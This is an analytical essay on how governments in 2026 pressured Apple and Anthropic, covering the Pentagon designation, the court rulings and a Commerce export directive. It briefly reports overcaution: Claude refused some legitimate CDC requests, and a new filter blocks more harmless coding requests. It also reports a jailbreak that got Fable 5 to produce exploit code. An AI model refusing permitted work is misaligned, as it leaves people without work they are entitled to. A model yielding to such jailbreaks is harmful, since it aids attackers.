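After losing in November, the government defended the notice. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a spokesperson compared it with a judge's power to authorise access to a criminal's home or car. The spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson also said that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions,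 not "the boardrooms of technology companies".

This argument is serious because Parliament passed the power openly, a Judicial Commissioner must approve each notice, and a company that redesigns its product can put evidence out of reach of every warrant. But voters can hardly hold ministers responsible for a decision they will not admit to making. As Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer at Royal Holloway, pointed out about this notice, secrecy is also easier to justify for an operation against a suspect than for a decision about a product that millions of people could use.

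In 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also disputed the claim that criminals would simply switch providers, and argued that the details of any such scheme would probably become public anyway. The government's argument for secrecy is stronger for the technical details, which might show criminals exactly which data is safe. The judges agreed that publishing all the material would damage national security, but left open how much of it they could release.

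### What made the order visible

| What happened | When | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Leak to the Washington Post | 7 February 2025 | A notice existed, and roughly what it demanded |
| Withdrawal of the feature | Later in February 2025 | Apple would no longer offer this protection in Britain |
| Statements by US leaders | February to August 2025 | Washington treated the reports as true and had pressed Britain to retreat |
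| Tribunal rulings | March 2025 to November 2026 | A hearing was taking place, then that Apple had brought it, then that the notice existed |

The leak contributed the most, because it allowed people to interpret everything else. Without it, the public would have seen Apple remove a feature with no explanation and, a few weeks later, a court listing with no names. Specialists would probably have guessed the connection. But the tribunal confirmed the notice in November largely because the notice was already common knowledge, and without the leak the Home Secretary would have had a much better argument for silence. Like Yahoo, Apple could not lawfully have caused the leak.

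Apple told customers more by withdrawing the feature than Levison could by closing Lavabit, because the withdrawal identified both the product and the country. According to Apple's British support page, the feature "continues to be available everywhere else in the world". Apple also gave up much less than Levison did. But the withdrawal gave the government much of what it wanted for British customers. Apple again holds the keys to the data of anyone who cannot turn the feature on, and can produce that data under a warrant. Signaling to customers in this way was therefore also partial compliance, which may be why the government did not publicly object.

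Apple could still say that it had "never built a backdoor or master key", and customers in other countries kept their protection. A firm gets this result only if it can remove the affected feature from one country without disabling the rest of the product.

American pressure was probably the main reason the order itself changed. Britain reportedly stopped demanding worldwide access after six months of complaints from Washington, before any court had ruled on whether the notice was lawful. The change protected Americans but did nothing for British users. Washington helped Apple because a foreign state's demands covered Americans' data. An American AI lab facing a secret demand from its own government would struggle to find an ally with similar influence.

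## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026?

Unlike Apple in Britain, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, the lab's AI model, for anything the law allows, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The Pentagon made its demand as a contract condition, and no gag order stopped the company from discussing it.

Anthropic later sued in two courts, which put emails, memos and sworn statements on the public record. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts that neither side contested.

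### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov on looser terms than commercial customers. Those terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

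These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

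Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He thought that today's models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, an objection that would weaken as models improved, and he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have met this concern, which was about surveillance that is already legal.

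Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until five in the afternoon on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and made two threats:

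- The department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency.
- Alternatively, it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require firms to give priority to national defence orders, and so compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Only the second was a threat of formal compulsion.

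Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He disclosed both threats and called them "inherently contradictory", because one was based on the company being a security risk and the other on its product being essential to national security. He accepted that the department could choose its contractors, and promised to keep Claude available until the department had a replacement.

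### Punishment in place of an order

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though departments that relied on it would have six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that he was directing his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He said the decision was final and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

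Neither post cited a statute. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, relied on two, from 2010 and 2018. On 2 March, three days after the posts had announced the outcome, Michael wrote four pages giving the government's reasons.

The government punished Anthropic for refusing instead of invoking the Defense Production Act. Officials therefore never had to show a judge that the act allowed them to rewrite a company's usage terms, and Anthropic never received an order it could challenge on that ground.

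The designation was probably the easier choice for the department. An order to keep supplying Claude would have needed a legal defence and amounted to admitting that the Pentagon depended on a company it was calling disloyal. Other vendors were available, so the department could do without Anthropic's consent. It still needed only a period of continued service, which it got because Amodei had already offered it. Trump nonetheless threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out.

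Negotiations continued until at least 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email suggests that some officials still saw the punishment as a way to get a better deal.

### What the refusal cost

Federal agencies reacted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the State Department told staff in a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission, Veterans Affairs and several others followed within days. The Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into contractors'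 agreements.

The larger danger was to Anthropic's private business, because many large companies also sell to the military. Anthropic told the courts that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it with concerns and that it feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence in Washington of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic was asking for emergency relief when it made these forecasts, so it had good reason to emphasise the danger. Still, Lin found that the government's actions threatened to cripple the company.

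By a rough calculation, the threat made refusing much more expensive. If the Pentagon had simply bought from someone else, Anthropic would have lost at most the $200 million agreement. The designation would cost a further $2 billion if "billions" is read at its lowest. If the firm thinks the government has an even chance of going through with it, refusal costs 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = $1.2 billion on average, six times as much as losing the agreement alone. If the firm is certain that the threat is real, refusal costs $2.2 billion. On either estimate, a firm that cared only about this year's revenue would have signed.

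Anthropic also had to sue twice, because the two statutes send challenges to different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in a ruling that criticised the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). On 8 April the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the parallel designation. In the order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges acknowledged that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, and agreed only to hear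 the case quickly.

### What the rivals did

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo of 27 February, which the news site The Information published the following week, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day it took his customer, so his opinion is not neutral evidence about the contract.

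Hegseth's January rule covered every AI supplier, so Google and Elon Musk's xAI would face the same "any lawful use" clause in a new contract. He said on 24 February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which implies that the Pentagon expected little resistance from them.

Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. Neither company filed one under its own name, although four technology trade associations did. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, the ACLU, a group of Catholic theologians, and Alan Rozenshtein, the scholar of surveillance intermediaries.

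As in the worked example, a rival was willing to supply the state, so the refusal did it little harm. But Claude was not easy to replace. In April Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed officials at several agencies on it. Around the same time, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Being hard to replace did not protect Anthropic from punishment, but it helped the company in court, because the government was seeking help from a firm it had declared a danger to national security.

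### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's main argument was that elected leaders and the law should settle how the armed forces fight. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

In his memo, Michael tried to show that the risk was practical. He pointed out that Anthropic can change a model's weights and the guardrails around it, and said the company had claimed an "approval role" in operational decisions. In a later sworn statement, he said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits at a meeting on 4 December, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to request one. A commander has good reason to dislike that arrangement. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but its offer would have involved the company more closely in individual operations than a flat prohibition.

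The memo also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. News reports that Anthropic put into the record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use.

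Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, filed the only brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that a critical supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses. An early analysis on the legal site Lawfare also accepted that Claude raised real questions about a vendor's reliability, but concluded that the designation went beyond what the law authorised.

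The argument is a strong reason not to buy Claude, since a customer that cannot accept a supplier's conditions should go elsewhere, and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. It is a much weaker reason to stop every military contractor from doing unrelated business with the company, because a contractor that uses Claude for its payroll gives Anthropic no say over any military operation. "Veto" also overstates what the contract terms could do. A soldier who ignored them would have put the department in breach of contract, but Claude would not have detected the breach.

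### Judge Lin finds unlawful retaliation

Lin ruled on 27 August, after five months in which the government produced its records. She decided almost every claim for Anthropic without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. The exceptions were one constitutional claim about the separation of powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

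The government's case had changed by then. Michael's memo had warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and the government did not rebut this. The department also tests each new version itself before anyone relies on it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin wrote that the remaining issue was "trust", and the department said it had lost trust in Anthropic partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

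For Lin, that was close to an admission. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for criticising them, and she concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". She relied on how the officials had behaved as much as on what they had written:

- Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that the company was essential to national security.
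- Immediately after it, Michael was still negotiating a contract.
- Months later, agencies were discussing how to use Mythos.

None of this fits a real fear of sabotage, so the threat the government never carried out became evidence against the one it did carry out. That evidence was available because Anthropic had refused the terms, published the threat and sued.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government imposed the penalties, and that the department had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping this step. The 2010 statute did not fit the case either, because it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed it out of concern about foreign attacks on the military's technology supply. It covers certain sensitive systems and does not let the secretary ban a firm from the rest of the government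 or order contractors to stop all business with it. The department also admitted that it had broken its own procedures, and its records did not describe any less drastic measures it had considered.

The judge did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She distinguished switching vendors, a customer's ordinary remedy that Anthropic had offered to make easy, from the penalties that went beyond it.

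### The appeals court upholds the other designation

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court was reviewing the designation under the 2018 law, which is worded differently.

| | 2010 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
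| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Which court reviews it | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the definition literally. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. Katsas reasoned that a person who shapes a product in this way can "manipulate" its operation so as to "deny" its function. He had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but he considered them irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

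Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely forever on an old model "trapped in amber". On less drastic measures, he accepted that the department could make "a clean break" without examining how every contractor used Claude.

This reading has some support in the text. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", and the list includes "extract data" without requiring malice. But the reasoning applies to every AI supplier, because all labs shape their models through training and all of those models refuse some requests. If that is enough, the secretary can treat any supplier as a supply-chain risk after also finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that there is no reasonable alternative. The court was deferential on both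 points.

The restrictions that worried the majority, refusals by the model itself, also differed somewhat from the ones in dispute, which were two contract exceptions for surveillance and weapons. Lin's account describes an episode in 2025 when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If Amodei had signed the Pentagon's version of the contract, Anthropic would still have trained the next Claude and could still have trained it to refuse. The majority's better evidence was the argument over the overseas operation, which showed that the contract clauses could leave commanders unsure of what they were allowed to do.

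The two courts disagreed more directly about the Constitution.

| Issue | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for publicly criticising its views | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| Could notice come afterwards? | No, the department had shown no urgency | Yes, the need to move quickly justified it |
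| Did the lack of notice matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic later responded and lost |

On the first issue, the timing supports the majority. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened the designation and made it conditional on a contract term. A company that signed would presumably have avoided it, whatever its chief executive had said in essays and interviews. Michael's memo is evidence against the majority. It states explicitly that the risk rose when Anthropic began to be hostile in the press, which is odd in a technical risk assessment. The contract dispute and the hostility in the press probably both motivated the designation, and the result depends on how much weight a court gives to the hostility.

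The majority's answer on notice is less convincing. The department sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. He had already said publicly in February that his decision was final, so Anthropic's failure to change his mind afterwards is little evidence of whether a hearing beforehand would have helped.

As in *Vullo*, the constitutional protection covered only speech. The D.C. Circuit did not treat declining a contract term as protected speech, and Lin treated the public criticism that accompanied the refusal as the protected act. A lab that refused the same clause privately and said nothing in public would therefore have had a weaker claim in either court.

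### Judge Henderson's dissent

Law & Crime reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had said at the 19 May hearing that she could not "for the life of me" see any evidence of malice. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box".

Her dissent, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at some length, reads "manipulate" in the company of the words around it. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe deliberate harm, so she took "manipulate" to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. The law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government happens to dislike. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her finding that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition. Her own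 words show the reverse, so the summary has probably lost a "not".)

Her distinction matters for any firm that refuses openly. Someone planning sabotage would accept the contract and hide the restriction, whereas Anthropic told the department what it would not agree to and offered to leave. Under the majority's reading, that openness does not help the firm legally. Henderson also considered the company that replaces Anthropic, which would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The next demand might be much harder for it to accept than "all lawful uses".

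The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the four trade groups that had filed a brief, raised the same worry for the technology industry in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It complained that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

### Two rulings in force

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so both results stand for now. Anthropic is free of one designation, but the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Hegseth claimed that military contractors could do no business at all with Anthropic, but Lin ruled this unlawful, and even the 2018 law covers only the department's own contracts and the subcontracts that serve them.

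On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling.

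Two writers on Lawfare thought the request for a rehearing had merit. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates suggests lawmakers had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and thought a rehearing likely. Three cases are a small sample, and Morse was writing on 20 November, when the petition was still undecided.

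## Which demands on AI labs can be kept from the public?

Hegseth's threats to Anthropic became public within two days because no gag order stopped Amodei from describing them. Some other powers that a state can use on an AI lab impose secrecy. The table lists the main American ones and, for comparison, the British notice that Apple received.

| Power | What it can require of a lab | Who reviews it | May the lab disclose it? |
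|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Put national defence orders ahead of other work; lawyers dispute whether it can make a lab drop safeguards | No judge in advance, but the lab can sue | Yes, unless the order is classified |
| Export-control letter | Get a licence before supplying a product to certain foreigners | No judge in advance, and Congress has limited the grounds for suing | Yes |
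| Surveillance directive | Help collect the communications of foreigners abroad | The FISA court approves the general rules and hears challenges | No, apart from counts in wide bands |
| National security letter | Hand over a customer's name, address and billing records | A judge, only if the lab or the FBI goes to court | Usually not |
| Search warrant | Hand over a user's conversations | A judge in advance | Yes, unless a judge adds a gag |
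| Invention secrecy order | Keep the invention in a patent application secret | The Commerce Secretary, on appeal | No |
| Classified contract | Whatever the lab agrees to | Nobody in advance | Not the classified terms |
| British technical capability notice | Keep or build the ability to give the authorities data | A Judicial Commissioner in advance | Not without the Home Secretary's permission |

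Government powers that come with a gag order mostly concern information. An official who wanted to change how a model behaves, or control who may use it, would turn to the Defense Production Act or export controls, and neither automatically bars the lab from disclosing the demand. A classified contract can cover a model's behaviour and stay secret, but the lab has to sign it.

The surveillance powers apply to a lab only if its chatbot counts as a communications service. Pfefferkorn argues that it does in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, because courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years. A Homeland Security agent relied on the Stored Communications Act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from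 an old template. The FBI has also obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a warrant that remains sealed. The laws on directives and national security letters use similar definitions, so a lab that must answer such warrants should probably expect those demands too.

A surveillance directive can also require technical assistance. The Lavabit case showed that an order about one customer can put pressure on a product's design, so a directive might require a lab to keep conversations it would otherwise delete. Using a directive to change what a model refuses to do would be much harder.

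Invention secrecy orders apply to patent applications whose publication would, in a defence agency's opinion, harm national security. They could stop a lab from publishing a safety technique it has applied to patent, but they don't apply to methods that a lab keeps as trade secrets and never files to patent.

### Can the Defense Production Act remove safeguards?

The president can use the act to make a company accept a defence contract and give it priority. The act covers services as well as goods. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, and the act protects a company that obeys from claims for damages.

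If Hegseth had carried out his threat, the government could have argued that it wanted a service Anthropic already supplied, without two contract clauses. Anthropic could have answered that the act only lets a customer's order be filled before others. Commerce Department rules allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. Claude Gov had always come with the limits on surveillance and weapons, so Anthropic could have called them regular terms. The government might have replied that this rule is about prices and payment, and that it could amend the rule anyway.

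Officials would have a weaker case if they wanted a model that refuses less. The lab would have to train a model it does not sell, much as the FBI wanted Apple to write new software in 2016, and it could raise the same objections Apple did about burden and compelled speech. No court has ruled on either objection.

President Biden used the act to make AI labs report safety test results. Republicans and the industry considered this an overreach, and Trump scrapped the requirement. By July 2026 Trump had not invoked the act for AI, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

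### Export-control letters

The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately. The letter does not need the public notice and comment that a general rule requires. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

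Companies that receive these letters can publish them, and securities law often requires large listed companies to disclose such events when a lot of money is at stake. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received a letter about its A100 and H100 chips on 26 August 2022 and told investors five days later that about $400 million of quarterly sales were at risk. In April 2025 it disclosed within a week that the government had imposed a licence requirement on its H20 chip, and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. A privately owned lab has no comparable duty, so the public might not hear about a letter unless the lab chose to disclose it.

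### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic released it only to vetted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of those safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of it.

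Officials say they made an informal request first. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Another official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Neither of Anthropic's two main statements about the episode mentions such a request. In a letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department whether officials had sought a voluntary pause and how long the company had to respond.

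The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

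Anthropic announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it was obeying the order but thought a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It also restated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

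The government published neither the letter nor an explanation, so for the first few days the public relied largely on Anthropic's account. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, and Bloomberg published one the next day. The letter matched the company's description of what the order required.

Anthropic's description of the jailbreak was less complete. On 12 June it wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, so the omission may not change the conclusion. But readers of the first statement alone could not have judged that, and a company in a dispute with its regulator has an interest in how it describes the evidence.

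### The government's reasons and its legal authority

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but did not explain how. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the letter in advance and said that none had to.

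The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but calls a licence requirement covering every foreigner unprecedented.

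It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question is an export, since the user receives only the model's reply. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the controls already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the department's likely reading as a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. But on that reasoning, a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

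No court ruled on this before the controls ended. Anthropic negotiated, while a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter listed three commitments, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own post gave more detail:

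- It trained a new filter, working closely with the government, that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests.
- It will give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

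Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. But the new filter changed how a commercial model behaves, and Anthropic built it after officials had taken the model offline, although the company maintained that the jailbreak exposed no special danger. The pressure led to more refusals in this case, but nothing in the procedure would prevent officials from using the same pressure to get fewer.

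Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so the public knows less about the settlement than about the order. The same source reports that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers no hearing or appeal.

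Disclosure did bring Anthropic allies. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and members of Congress demanded an explanation within a week. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much this support mattered compared with the new filter, or with the government's worry about damaging confidence in American AI.

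### Requests that are voluntary in form

Weeks earlier, a similar problem had ended without an order. Officials considered export controls because they were concerned that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked the company's access, and the administration held off, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Duncan does not say whether officials asked Anthropic to revoke access. The public learned about the episode from the press, and there was no order to publish or challenge.

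OpenAI also complied with a government request when it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it disclosed the request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". After the wider release in July he called the process very productive.

Both companies were dealing with a three-week-old policy. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form, with classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers.

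Kessler later told the House committee that companies ignoring the order's procedure now know his bureau can restrict who gets their models, according to S&P Global. A lab can still legally refuse, but it does so knowing that the government took a rival's products offline in June.

The administration presented the detailed framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes parts of it, citing people familiar with it and other press reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Companies submit models that are nearly ready for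 launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments where even the developer's staff have limited access.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." On 9 September it published a coalition letter urging Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller labs feared that customers would prefer models that looked government-approved.

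Supporters include Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official, who told Axios that the administration's efforts were right given where things stood, though he blamed earlier inaction for the situation. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks classified, because published tests could show adversaries which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models to pass them. That case does not explain why the public can't know which models the framework covers, who makes the decisions or what happens when a lab disagrees.

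The framework's existence is public, but what officials ask for during a review can be kept private. If a reviewer wanted a safeguard changed before launch, the lab could make the change during the 30 days. Outsiders would see only the finished product and could not tell whether the change was the lab's idea.

The public knows more about what companies promised in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors might notice a safety rule that changed without a recorded reason, but only if their instructions cover such changes and they can see classified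 work.

### China's rules for its own labs

China openly regulates what models may say. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must have many public chatbots assessed and registered before launch, and what the chatbots generate must reflect "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones. The 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. A Chinese lab is therefore far less able to insist on a formal order or publicise a private request, and outsiders can infer little from its silence.

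### Has anyone documented a covert demand?

No public record shows a government secretly ordering an AI lab to change its safety policy. The closest documented cases are the Pentagon's private pressure on Anthropic in autumn 2025, the June directive, and the Korean company's loss of access, all of which became public. Outsiders know much less about how other suppliers changed their terms to meet Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule.

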